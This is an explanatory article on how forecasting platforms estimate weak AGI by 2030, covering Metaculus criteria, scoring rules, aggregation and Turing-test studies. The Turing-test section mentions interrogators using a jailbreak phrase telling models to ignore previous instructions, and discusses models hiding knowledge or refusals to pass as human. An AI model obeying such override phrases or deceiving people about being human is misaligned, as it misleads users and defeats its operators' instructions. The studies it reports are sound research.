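# Forecasting-platform probabilities for weak AGI by 2030: how they are made and what they tell us

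## What the platforms ask and what they currently say

A forecasting platform is a website that collects many people's estimates of whether, or when, something will happen and publishes a single combined figure. Several carry questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely, AI that can handle most of the intellectual work people do. The best-known figure comes from Metaculus, where users forecast without staking money. Anthony (2020) opened its question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, on 18 January 2020, and it can run until 2200. A copy of the site's question list dated 26 October 2026 gives a median answer of 3 September 2027, with quartiles of 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029, from about 1,800 forecasters. The upper quartile falls two months before the end of 2029, which implies a roughly three-in-four chance that such a system is devised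 before 2030.

In this question, weak AGI means a single AI system that meets four set criteria, which is narrower than the name suggests. According to The Decoder, the criteria include solving the maths part of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

The date of that copy is uncertain, because a search index lists the same page under 26 July. The weak AGI question had 682 comments, against 617 in a Metaculus copy of 20 June, so the reading is later than the June one, though possibly by only a few weeks. If the October date is right, the forecast still put a quarter of the probability on dates before 23 September 2026 (the lower quartile), even though the question was still open a month after that date. Some forecasters may think that a qualifying system already exists and only awaits confirmation. Others have presumably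 not updated their forecasts.

Either way, the reading predates a report of 5 November 2026 from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR concluded that AI development at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is now very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, as measured by scores on well-specified tests. METR attributed most of the speedup to help from AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so it is hard to know how much a careful forecaster should change their probability in response.

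### Who does the forecasting

Metaculus is open to anyone. Its users don't bet money, but some of its contests pay prizes. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* announces a $10,000 pool for the best forecasters, and AI forecasting agents may also enter.

On Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade with real money. The usual contract pays $1 if an event occurs and nothing if it does not. HR News' *Betting on the Ballot* (2026) gives the conventional interpretation that a price of 60 cents means a 60% chance. Both sites are large, but AI is a minor part of their business. Sports account for more than 85% of Kalshi's trading volume, and The Straits Times' *Prediction markets face US midterms test as election bets soar* (2026) reported more than $1.48 billion in bets on the November 2026 US midterms.

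Manifold also works like a market, but with play money. Users write most of the questions, so it has many AGI markets that use their creators' own definitions.

Other forecasts come from invited panels, where the organiser picks the forecasters. The main one for this subject is LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs with AI experts and "superforecasters" (generalists with a strong record on earlier questions). LEAP surveyed them on AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026, according to a comparison of how different groups define the term in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026).

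### One phrase, several events

"AGI by 2030" could refer to any of the following.

| Source | What has to happen | Form of the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metaculus, weak AGI question | One system meets four criteria | Median 3 September 2027 |
| Metaculus, strong AGI question | One system meets harder criteria, including robotics and a two-hour Turing test | Median 8 November 2030 |
| Manifold, yearly markets | An AI can in theory do any intellectual task a human can | A probability for each year |
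| Kalshi and Polymarket, early 2025 | OpenAI announces that it has AGI before the end of the year | A contract price |
| LEAP panel, in Lee's account | AI beats top-tenth experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost | Median 2050 |

The two Metaculus rows are the most informative comparison because they come from the same site on the same day and, presumably, from largely the same people. The change of wording moves the median by more than three years. The probability for 2030 is roughly three in four for weak AGI but less than one in two for strong AGI, since the median for the strong AGI question falls late in 2030.

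A third question on the same list is how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. The median answer is 28.1, which, counted from September 2027, gives January 2030, about ten months before the median date for the strong AGI question. The site's users probably don't expect superintelligence before a system that passes the general AI tests, since medians of separate questions can't simply be added together, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence one. But the robotics requirement may also be making the strong AGI date later, in which case that date is a poor guide to when AI becomes very capable at everything else.

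People who quote these figures often leave out the question's wording. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, reported that as of February 2026 Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033. Those figures are for the strong AGI question. The review mentions that the definition has four conditions, and criticises it, but someone who remembers only "Metaculus, 2033" and then sees "Metaculus, 2027" elsewhere will think the forecasters changed their minds or one of the writers made a mistake.

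Questions on different sites can also share a name but have different resolution rules. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* took its title from Metaculus and cited the Metaculus forecast date, which was 18 October 2025 when the market opened. But a yes on Manifold also required industry experts to agree, so anyone who bought "yes" was betting partly on AI and partly on what a vaguely specified group would be willing to declare. One trader refused to bet on those terms because they thought industry experts were biased. In March 2025 the price was 29%.

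Some forecasts don't define AGI at all. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". Lee asks how anyone will score that prediction a year from now, and his complaint seems right. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, whether 2027 will be "especially hot" is a bad question, but whether a named NASA dataset will rank it as the warmest year on record is a good one, because everybody knows in advance where to look for the answer.

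### Reading a distribution over dates

On a date question, a forecaster spreads 100% of her belief across possible dates rather than giving a single probability. Her probability that the event happens by a given day is the total she has placed on or before that day. The median is the day on which this running total reaches 50%, and the lower and upper quartiles are the days on which it reaches 25% and 75%. Suppose you expect a parcel and think there is a 25% chance that it comes by Tuesday, 50% by Wednesday and 75% by Friday. Tuesday is your lower quartile, Wednesday your median and Friday your upper quartile. The remaining 25% covers everything later, including the chance that the parcel never comes.

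In a copy of the weak AGI question from August 2025, Metaculus gave a median of 19 April 2027, with a lower quartile of 9 January 2026 and an upper quartile of 5 June 2030. It put 0.1% of the probability before March 2020 and 2.3% after the year 2200. The distribution is skewed toward later dates, with the upper quartile more than 37 months after the median and the lower quartile 15 months before it.

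This lean is the reason to report a median rather than an average. The 2.3% of probability beyond 2200 lies at least 173 years after the median, so it alone adds about 0.023 × 173 ≈ 4 years to the average. Its distance doesn't affect the median, which depends only on how much probability lies on each side.

The difference between a median and an average matters when comparing sites. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the criteria of the Metaculus strong AGI question word for word, and in April 2026 it displayed an "expected" year of 2036, which is an average. The gap between 2036 and the Metaculus median could come partly from real disagreement and partly from a long tail of late dates, which pulls an average later than a median. We can't tell from the headline numbers alone how much comes from each.

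### Calibration, accuracy and scores

After the midterms, Kalshi announced that its markets had correctly predicted 98% of the races with a declared winner. According to UA.News' *Kalshi claims 98% accuracy in US election forecasts*, the company took the favourite in each market at 5 p.m. Eastern Time, shortly before the first polls closed, and counted how many won. This accuracy figure treats a 55% favourite the same as a 99% favourite. Ross Dalke of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said that the early count included only races that already had a result, which may be easier to predict, and that many races were fairly predictable anyway.

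Calibration is a different property. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events they gave about a 70% chance happen, and likewise at 20%, 90% and every other probability. If Kalshi's favourites had stood at 90% on average and 98% of them won, the high success rate would have hidden bad calibration, because the market's probabilities for them were too low.

A similar check on the 2026 primaries found an error in the other direction. The Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group, examined Kalshi's day-before odds in 645 contests, according to HR News. In the races it classed as competitive, underdogs won roughly 30% more often than the prices implied. At that rate, candidates priced at 20% would win about 26% of the time. The group has a point of view, and this is one analysis. Academic studies have generally found prediction markets well calibrated, according to The Straits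 Times.

Calibration alone is not enough either. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy. Forecasting researchers therefore use scores that reward both calibration and moving away from the base rate when there is reason to. Two of these scores are especially common.

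The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability given to event i, oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of forecasts. Lower scores are better. A perfect score is 0, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

The log score looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

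Log score = ln(p) if the event happens, ln(1 − p) if it does not

The score is always zero or negative, and closer to zero is better. On a date question, the same formula uses the probability density, which measures how concentrated the forecaster's probability was around the date the event occurred.

Take a single forecast of 75%, about what Metaculus implies for weak AGI before 2030.

| | Event happens | Event does not happen | Always saying 50% |
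| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brier score | (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625 | (0.75 − 0)² = 0.5625 | 0.25 |
| Log score | ln 0.75 = −0.29 | ln 0.25 = −1.39 | −0.69 |

If the question resolves "no", this forecaster's Brier score is nine times what it would be for a "yes", and much worse than that of someone who said 50%. But 75% can still be a good forecast. A well-calibrated forecaster who says 75% on many questions will see a "no" one time in four and average 0.1875.

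The Brier score and the log score penalize confident mistakes differently. The Daily Upside's *Midterms to Subject Prediction Markets to Reputational Stress Test* lists a 2026 market that gave Flávio Bolsonaro roughly 80% in Brazil's presidential election and another that gave Francesca Hong 95% in a Wisconsin primary. Both candidates lost. The Brier scores for these forecasts are 0.64 and 0.90, and the log scores are −1.61 and −3.00. If the market had given Hong 99%, the Brier score would have risen only to 0.98, while the log score would have fallen to −4.61. At 100%, the log score is minus infinity, and the average stays there however good later forecasts are.

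*AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of studies on AI forecasters, cites work by Phan and colleagues that improved a Brier score from 0.0999 to 0.0934 using Platt scaling, which fits a curve to past forecasts and outcomes and uses it to adjust new probabilities. A calibrated forecaster who said 90% on every question would score about 0.09. Scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare, because easy questions improve everyone's score.

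Both scores are *proper*, which means that a forecaster gets the best score she can expect by stating exactly what she believes. For the Brier score a line of algebra shows why. Suppose that she believes the probability is q and reports p. Her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term depends only on her belief, so her report can't change it. The first is zero when p = q and grows as her report moves away from her belief in either direction. If she believes 75%, an honest report has an expected score of 0.1875. Inflating it to 100% or hedging to 50% raises the expected score to 0.25.

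Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. For example, a site could set the penalty equal to the distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring it. Someone who believes the probability is 75% and forecasts 75% would then have an expected penalty of 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375. If she forecast 100% instead, she would have a one-in-four chance of a penalty of 1 and otherwise none, for an expected penalty of 0.25. Under this rule, everyone who believes the probability is above 50% would minimise their expected penalty by forecasting 100%, so the published crowd figure would show which side people favoured but not how sure they were.

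## The criteria for weak AGI and who decides whether they are met

A platform can score a forecast only after someone decides what happened. For weak AGI, that decision depends on resolution criteria that Anthony wrote in 2020 and that have since changed.

In the first version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, the word "weak" did not appear. Anthony wanted a definition that rested on established benchmarks, and he conceded that it set a somewhat lower bar than a separate Metaculus question on whether machines match human intelligence. His criteria describe one software system that can do four things, all of them easy for a typical person with a college education:

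- reliably pass a Turing test hard enough to win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to;
- match the 75th percentile of human students on the whole mathematics section of an SAT from about 2015 to 2020, working only from images of the pages;
- learn Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms with less than the equivalent of 100 hours of real-time play.

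By March 2023, when Our World in Data (2023) reproduced the question, the title referred to a "weakly general AI system" instead. The new title fits the criteria better, since few people would call a system AGI just because it can do these four things.

Another edit changed the event being forecast. The first version allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data. Later copies lack this limit, and it is unclear when the limit was removed. People still cited it in arguments after the title had changed, so either it was still in place then or they were reading old copies.

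AI companies train their models on huge amounts of web text, where SAT practice papers are easy to find, and they rarely publish a full list of their training data. Hardly any developer could have shown that its model qualified while the limit was in place. Now that the limit is gone, a model may pass partly because it has seen the same questions before. Early medians and today's are therefore forecasts of slightly different events, and the later event is easier to achieve.

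### The Turing test

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The best evidence that a machine can pass is Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a human and an AI at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then had to say which one was human. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes and eight messages.

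Jones and Bergen tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B with two prompts. The shorter prompt told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it some background, such as recent news. The "persona" prompt also told it to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had chosen this persona after a trial of five prompts and seven models. For comparison, they also tested OpenAI's older GPT-4o and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

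The first three columns of figures show how often interrogators picked the AI over the real person. The last column, calculated from the overall rate, will matter for the Loebner Prize.

| AI witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall | Chance of fooling at least 2 of 4 judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | 94% |
| LLaMa, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 77% |
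| LLaMa, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | 49% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | 45% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | 20% |

Interrogators in both groups picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human more often than they picked the actual human. They identified the human in 77% of the games against ELIZA, so they weren't simply guessing. The GPT-4.5 result is also a clear advance on the same researchers' earlier work. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) used an easier format in which each participant talked to only one witness. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and actual humans 67% of the time.

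But the Metaculus criterion refers to the Loebner Prize, whose finals were much longer. The LessWrong post *On the Loebner Silver Prize* reconstructed the 2018 format from archived pages. In each of four 25-minute rounds, four judges each questioned one bot and one human. To win silver, a bot had to fool half the judges. The contest took place once more, in 2019, without judges in the usual role, and then ended.

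Fooling half of four judges is a noisy standard. Suppose that a bot imitates people perfectly, so that every judge has to guess. The bot fools each judge with probability 1/2, and its chance of fooling at least two of the four is

1 − (1/2)⁴ − 4 × (1/2)⁴ = 11/16 ≈ 69%

So a perfect bot would miss the medal almost a third of the time. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with the win rates from the five-minute games, which would give ELIZA silver in almost one contest out of four. This assumes that judges decide independently and that longer questioning wouldn't expose more bots. The second assumption is surely false for ELIZA. Still, one medal would prove little, and a lot depends on the word "reliably" in the criterion, which Metaculus didn't define with a number. After the first contest, Shieber (1993) argued in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* that the competition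 had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome.

Metaculus administrators have since clarified that they interpret the Loebner condition as requiring an adversarial test with reasonably well informed judges. They based this on old transcripts in which the organisers had put Winograd schemas to the bots. AISB, the society that ran the contest, published the 2018 selection questions, which include an example. The bots had to say what was too long if someone went to the toilet during a film "because it was too long", and one began its reply by suggesting the toilet.

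Most of the interrogators in the GPT-4.5 study didn't try anything like this. According to Jones and Bergen, they made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most accurate interrogators were those who said something bizarre to see how the witness would react or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling it to ignore its previous instructions. An informed judge would probably start with these tactics, and would have 25 minutes to follow up on anything odd.

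It is less clear how much expertise helps. Jones and Bergen (2023) found in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* that people who knew more about language models, or had played more games, were better at spotting the AI. The GPT-4.5 study found no consistent effect of such knowledge across its two groups. Neither study recruited a panel of experts, though, and students who read a lot about chatbots may be worse at spotting them than people who have spent years analyzing them.

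A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of the paper *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* made a reasonable counterargument, that Turing's own prediction concerned "five minutes of questioning". By that standard a machine has now passed, about 25 years later than he expected. Another participant accepted this but thought a stricter test on Metaculus was still useful. GPT-4.5 is now an old model, and a newer one might well hold up for longer, but the five-minute result doesn't show that it would.

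Metaculus has had trouble resolving related questions. The Loebner criterion links to *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, which forecasters gave a 60% probability. As of December 2024, that question had closed but had not been resolved. Another question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), was resolved as "Ambiguous", presumably because the prize no longer existed.

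Forecasters seem to expect a more lenient Turing test for weak AGI than the one in Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). In October 2025, seven months after the GPT-4.5 paper, Metaculus' estimate was 10 May 2029 for that test and 17 October 2027 for weak AGI, about 19 months earlier. Weak AGI requires three things besides the Loebner condition, so it could not come first if that condition were as hard as the long test. However, only 175 people had answered the question about the long test.

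### Winograd schemas and the SAT

A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that a reader can only resolve by knowing something about the world. In a well-known example, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too big. "It" must refer to the trophy, but if we change "big" to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The two sentences have the same structure, so grammar doesn't help the reader choose.

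The puzzles were supposed to be too hard for programs that had only learned which words tend to occur together. OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* reports that the existing test set, at least, failed in this aim, and that statistical methods did far better on it than anyone had anticipated. That may be why Anthony asked for a "robust" version. His example was Winogrande, a much larger collection whose makers removed many items that word associations alone could solve.

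The business professor Ethan Mollick thinks AI has already met this criterion. In February 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with a test equivalent to the Loebner Prize, which left only the Atari game. This is weak evidence because it is a second-hand summary of a social media post, and GPT-3 could have passed the "Winograd Schema Challenge" without reaching 90% on a robust version. The most widely used test items have also been public for years, and no version of the Metaculus question limited how many of them a system could see in training.

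The summary also describes the SAT criterion imprecisely, as "75% SAT performance". The criterion requires a score at the 75th percentile, which was 600 in 2016. A score of 600 requires a modest level of mathematics. When Anthony wrote the question, the harder part was probably working from images, because the system has to read equations, graphs and diagrams off the page.

Today's best models can very likely do this. Even critics grant them a lot of mathematical skill. In *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra* (August 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that GPT-6 Astra appeared to be great at some forms of maths, but that this didn't mean it could read PDFs reliably. That is a fair warning about exam pages. But anyone with the old papers could check in an afternoon, and the only serious obstacle to a clean result was the limit on training data, which later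 copies lack.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge is a platform game from 1984 in which the player explores an underground pyramid, collects keys and avoids traps. It became a standard challenge for AI because a player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points. A program that learns from its score therefore has very little to learn from at first. The time limit of 100 hours makes the task harder, since it allows only 21.6 million frames of play at 60 frames a second. Programs built to play games got past the first level years ago, but they needed far more practice than that.

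In September 2026, Joey Krug, an investor and a co-founder of the prediction market Augur, ran GPT-6 Astra on the game. Astra reached level 3 but paused often to reason, and Krug doubted that the run met the detailed criteria.

The pauses matter for two reasons. The first is the 100-hour limit, since "the equivalent of" real-time play could mean time on the game's own clock, which stops during a pause, or time that passes for the person watching. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes a run by another enthusiast, CozyBlaze, who paused Portal whenever the model was thinking. The full recordings last about 24 hours, and the video without the pauses lasts about two. Both are well below 100 hours, so if Astra takes a similar amount of time on Montezuma's Revenge, the limit isn't the main obstacle.

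The other reason is that pausing makes the game easier. A human player has to time each jump while the game is running, whereas a model that can pause the game has unlimited time to plan. The phrase "standard controls" arguably rules this out, but the criterion doesn't mention pausing.

Other details could disqualify a run. In the Portal experiment, Astra received the position of the player's character as well as screenshots. The same help in Montezuma's Revenge would break the rule that the system works only from what is on the screen. Reaching level 3 doesn't prove that a player has entered all 24 rooms. Astra's training data also presumably included guides to such an old and famous game. If it learned the map from them, whether that counts as learning the game in under 100 hours is unclear. Anthony's first version limited SAT papers in the training data but not walkthroughs.

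ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a more controlled test, using a benchmark of unfamiliar games. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, and it worked out rules for each game and recorded them in its own shorthand. This is strong evidence that Astra can learn a new game efficiently. But the ARC games wait for the player to move, so they don't test timing, and neither does Montezuma's Revenge when it is played with pauses.

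Metaculus has made no publicly known ruling on Krug's run. The question was still open in the latest copy of the list from Metaculus, but that copy's date is uncertain, and it may be older than the run.

### One system for all four

The question requires a single "unified" system to meet all the criteria, so separate systems that each meet one would not count. Anthony explained that the system should, for example, be able to talk through its reasoning on an SAT problem, or report its progress and name the objects it sees during the game. He wanted to exclude a set of specialised programs joined together just to meet the criteria, not to test introspection.

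Mollick's list doesn't meet the unity requirement because it credits three different models, which OpenAI released over roughly five years, rather than one system. On Manifold's market about weak AGI by the end of 2025, a trader who bet 500 units of play money on "no" cited this requirement and Montezuma's Revenge as the reasons.

The requirement was easier to apply in 2020, when the obvious way to cheat was to connect a language program to a separate game-playing program. Today's general models handle text, images and games with one neural network, but they depend on surrounding software, often called a harness, to pass them information and carry out their actions. The harness can greatly affect a model's score. ARC Prize found that Astra scored 62.7% with its standard harness, which lets the model keep notes, and 99.9% with one that also preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses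 long conversations.

It seems reasonable to count the model and its harness as one system, as long as the harness is the same for every task. A harness written specially for Montezuma's Revenge, with its own code for mapping rooms, would look much more like the bundle that Anthony wanted to exclude. The wording doesn't define a boundary between these cases, and somebody may eventually have to.

### Who settles the question

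The question can resolve if someone demonstrates directly that a system meets the criteria, or if the system's developers make a confident and credible statement that it does. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, Anthony and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote.

However, nobody has to run the tests, and few people have much reason to. The Loebner Prize no longer exists, so someone would have to recruit judges and human witnesses for several hours of questioning. Companies have better ways to impress customers than showing that their system can play an Atari game and do well on an old SAT exam.

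The models that companies sell are also badly suited to a Turing test. Their makers train them to refuse dangerous requests, so a judge can ask how to make a chemical weapon and recognize the model by its polite refusal. A developer could probably build or instruct a version that hides this better, but it would have to do so deliberately. A company's announcement that it has reached AGI wouldn't be enough unless the company also claimed that its system met these particular criteria.

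The question can therefore stay open long after a capable system exists. When it is resolved, the official date may be in the past, because it is the first day on which a public report described the system and its capabilities. Suppose a company launches a model in late 2026, and in 2030 a university group finds that it passes all four tests. Whether weak AGI officially arrived before 2030 would depend on which date is chosen. One could argue for the launch date, since the company described the model and its capabilities then, or for 2030, since nobody had described the relevant results earlier.

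Because of this rule, forecasters can reasonably leave some probability on dates that have already passed. The rule also means that on 1 January 2030 we may still not know whether the criteria were met before 2030.

### From the criteria to general intelligence

Critics of the question say that a system could pass every test without being even weakly generally intelligent. The wording doesn't forbid training a model for exactly these tasks. A developer could take an existing language model and fine-tune it (train it further on a narrow set of examples) until it could handle Winograd schemas, SAT problems and Montezuma's Revenge. The result would be a single network, so it would meet the unity requirement. But the model might be no better at anything else, and narrow fine-tuning can make a model worse at unrelated tasks.

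Defenders reply that the four tasks are so different that a single system able to do all of them could probably do many other things. They can add that nobody seems to have built the fine-tuned model, although it may well have been possible for some time. This defence works if the first system to pass is a general-purpose model that nobody trained for the tests. It fails if somebody builds a system specifically to pass them, and either system would meet the criteria.

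A few abilities may be weaker evidence of general ability in an AI than in a person. A person who can hold a conversation, do SAT maths and learn a video game can usually learn an ordinary job as well. Marcus argues that assuming the same of AI is a fallacy of composition, the mistake of thinking that what is true of a part is true of the whole. He was writing about Astra's results in mathematics, where, unlike in much other work, a computer can check answers and generate endless practice material. The four tasks are also short, so a system could pass them all and still be unable to manage a project that takes several weeks.

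The history of the tests partly supports him. Researchers expected Winograd schemas to require real understanding, but statistical methods did well on them. In the Turing test studies, judges relied more on style and personality than on signs of intelligence. Some of the most accurate verdicts in the GPT-4.5 study came from interrogators who noticed that a witness didn't know something any AI would know. A bot therefore has to hide some of its knowledge to pass. Steve Worswick, who created the 2018 Loebner bronze medallist Mitsuku, made the same point using a question about the population of Norway. He said "no idea" is a more human answer than the exact number, but it is neither intelligent nor useful.

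The criteria can also be too strict. An AI that could do most office work would be very important by almost any definition, but it might never meet the criteria because it is too slow to play a real-time game or because its developer won't let it pretend to be human.

The criteria are defensible because the alternatives are less likely to produce a clear answer. A question about whether AGI exists would turn into an argument about the word, as with the Manifold market that depended on what "industry experts" would agree to. More important abilities, such as doing AI research, are also hard to define in a question. For example, another Metaculus question is about an AI that could build a programming system able to write speech-recognition software from scratch. Some commenters argue that current models already meet this condition because they can follow standard recipes, but that is not the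 ability the question's author was worried about.

Harder criteria don't remove the problem either. Metaculus' strong AGI question has harder criteria, but traders in a very small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, give a 76% chance that the system that resolves the Metaculus question will fall short of what the market's creator would call AGI.

If a question is written so that anyone can settle it, the event it describes will probably differ somewhat from the idea behind it. That is acceptable as long as forecasters answer the question as written, but it is unclear how many do. Metaculus counts forecasts from people who have read the full criteria and may be thinking mostly about Atari emulators and whether anyone will organise a Turing test, as well as from people who have read only the title and may be thinking about when AI will be able to do their job.

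## How individual forecasts become one probability for 2030

A Metaculus user forecasting weak AGI starts with a bell-shaped curve on a timeline that ends in 2200. She drags sliders to set the most likely date and the width of the curve. She can also add more curves and give each one a weight, which helps if she thinks a system will pass the tests either very soon or not for decades. Any probability she assigns to dates after 2200 goes into a separate total.

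The site records the curve and the exact time she submitted it. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the site also adds a uniform distribution over the whole range to every curve for scoring, so that nobody gets an extremely bad score for giving a date zero probability. This addition makes up roughly 1% of the total probability.

### Newer forecasts count for more

To calculate the community prediction, Metaculus keeps only the latest forecast from each user and by default leaves out bots. It numbers these forecasts from oldest (n = 1) to newest and gives forecast n a weight proportional to

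e^√n

In a crowd of five, the newest forecast gets 32% of the weight and the oldest gets 9%. The weak AGI question has about 1,800 forecasters, and with that many, the formula concentrates the weight on a small minority made up of the newest forecasts.

| Newest forecasts, out of 1,800 | Share of the total weight |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.2% |
| 57 | 50% |
| 186 | 90% |
| 361 | 99% |

The community prediction is mostly the opinion of the last couple of hundred people to submit a forecast. That group could be even smaller, because some of the 1,800 forecasters may have withdrawn their forecasts. If only 400 forecasts remained, the newest 26 would carry half the weight. Metaculus wants the community prediction to respond to big changes of opinion without being very sensitive to outliers, and the formula roughly achieves this. A few dozen new forecasts can move the figure a lot, but one person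 can change the probability for 2030 by about one percentage point at most.

The weights depend on the order in which forecasts were made, not on their age. If nobody forecast on a question for three years, its newest forecast would still have the largest weight, and the published figure would not change.

### Median or mean

Metaculus usually describes the community prediction as a recency-weighted median. This is accurate for yes-or-no questions, where each forecast is a single number. On date questions, the site very likely takes a weighted average of users' distributions instead, although its short descriptions don't make this clear. For each date, it averages the probabilities users give to the event happening by then. The published median is the date on which this average reaches 50%.

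The choice matters most when one forecaster disagrees strongly with the rest. Suppose five people forecast when weak AGI will arrive, and one of them, E, thinks the others are badly wrong. The table shows the probability each person gives to weak AGI arriving before the end of each year. This example leaves out recency for now.

| Forecaster | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2029 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
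| A | 60% | 75% | 85% |
| B | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| C | 45% | 60% | 75% |
| D | 35% | 50% | 70% |
| E | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Median of the five | 45% | 60% | 75% |
| Mean of the five | 38% | 51% | 63% |

Without E, the median and mean for 2029 would both be 77.5%. Including E lowers the median by 2.5 points and the mean by 14.5. The combined distribution reaches 50% around the start of May 2028 if medians are used, and in late November 2028 if means are used.

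Recent forecasts get more weight, so the timing of E's forecast matters. If the others forecast in alphabetical order, the weighted mean for 2029 is 53% when E forecasts last and 69% when E forecasts first. The weighted median changes less, from 70% to 75%.

Averaging distributions still limits how far one extreme forecaster can move the result. E is one of five forecasters, so even a forecast of 0% for 2029 would lower the unweighted mean by only one more point. Averaging the dates would have no such limit. If E's median is 2150, the average of the five median dates is around 2052, although the other four all expect weak AGI by the end of 2028. A commenter in *Metaculus and medians* gave the weak AGI question as an example where this kind of average would be silly. Another objection in the same discussion was that medians hide the outliers and long tails, which may be what a reader most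 needs to know about. Averaging the distributions is a reasonable compromise because E's doubts affect the result without dominating it.

### The discontinued Metaculus prediction

Until November 2024, Metaculus also calculated a second aggregate, the Metaculus prediction. It weighted users by their past performance, whereas the community prediction gives a newcomer the same weight as an expert who forecast at about the same time. Metaculus also "extremised" the result to compensate for systematic biases.

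Extremising a probability means pushing it away from 50%. If ten people each have a different piece of evidence that an event will happen, and each says 70%, someone with all ten pieces would be more confident than any of them, so the crowd's 70% is too cautious. A simple correction converts the probability to odds and raises the odds to a power. With a power of 1.5, 70% becomes 78%, and a 76% chance of weak AGI before 2030 would become 85%. Metaculus used a more complicated model, so these numbers are only an illustration. The argument depends on people having different evidence. AGI forecasters mostly read about the same model releases and benchmark results, so the crowd may already be as confident as it should be.

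Weighting forecasters by their past record improved accuracy only slightly. On questions that resolved in 2021, the Metaculus prediction, which uses this weighting, had a Brier score of 0.107, against 0.108 for the community prediction (lower is better). *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* tested a more drastic version using Metaculus data on yes-or-no questions and found that a small group of accomplished forecasters almost always did worse than the whole crowd. One commenter replied that Metaculus forecasters are generally unpaid, and that the best professional traders might be a better test.

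Metaculus used to hide the Metaculus prediction until a question closed, and the weak AGI question doesn't close until 2200. Older articles that quote "Metaculus" on weak AGI are therefore almost certainly quoting the community prediction.

### What a forecaster earns on a question that closes in 2200

Metaculus scores forecasts at every moment of a question and averages those scores from the question's opening to its scheduled close. A forecast keeps gaining or losing points until its author changes or withdraws it. Metaculus chose this method to reward people for updating, which keeps the published forecasts current.

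If a question resolves early, the time between the resolution and the scheduled close scores zero. The *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a question about whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve early only as "yes", since a "no" has to wait until 2030. Without the zeros, the early days would count for more if the answer turned out to be "yes", so forecasters could improve their scores by starting close to 100% and lowering their forecasts later.

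They also remove nearly all of the reward on the weak AGI question, because it isn't scheduled to close until 2200. Suppose a user submits a forecast on 26 October 2026 and the question resolves with a date of 1 January 2028. Her forecast will have stood for 432 of the question's roughly 65,700 days, or 0.66% of its lifetime. The Baseline score compares a forecast with an even spread over the range, and on date questions it can run from −230 to +183. After averaging, she would get between −1.5 and +1.2 points. The median score on date questions is +14.

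Updating a forecast earns even less. Those best and worst scores imply that doubling the probability density on the correct date is worth about 35 points for as long as the new forecast stands. If she does this in October 2026, it adds 0.2 points to her final score. If Metaculus had scheduled the question to close in 2035, with a "later than 2035" option, the same improvement would be worth about 12 times as much.

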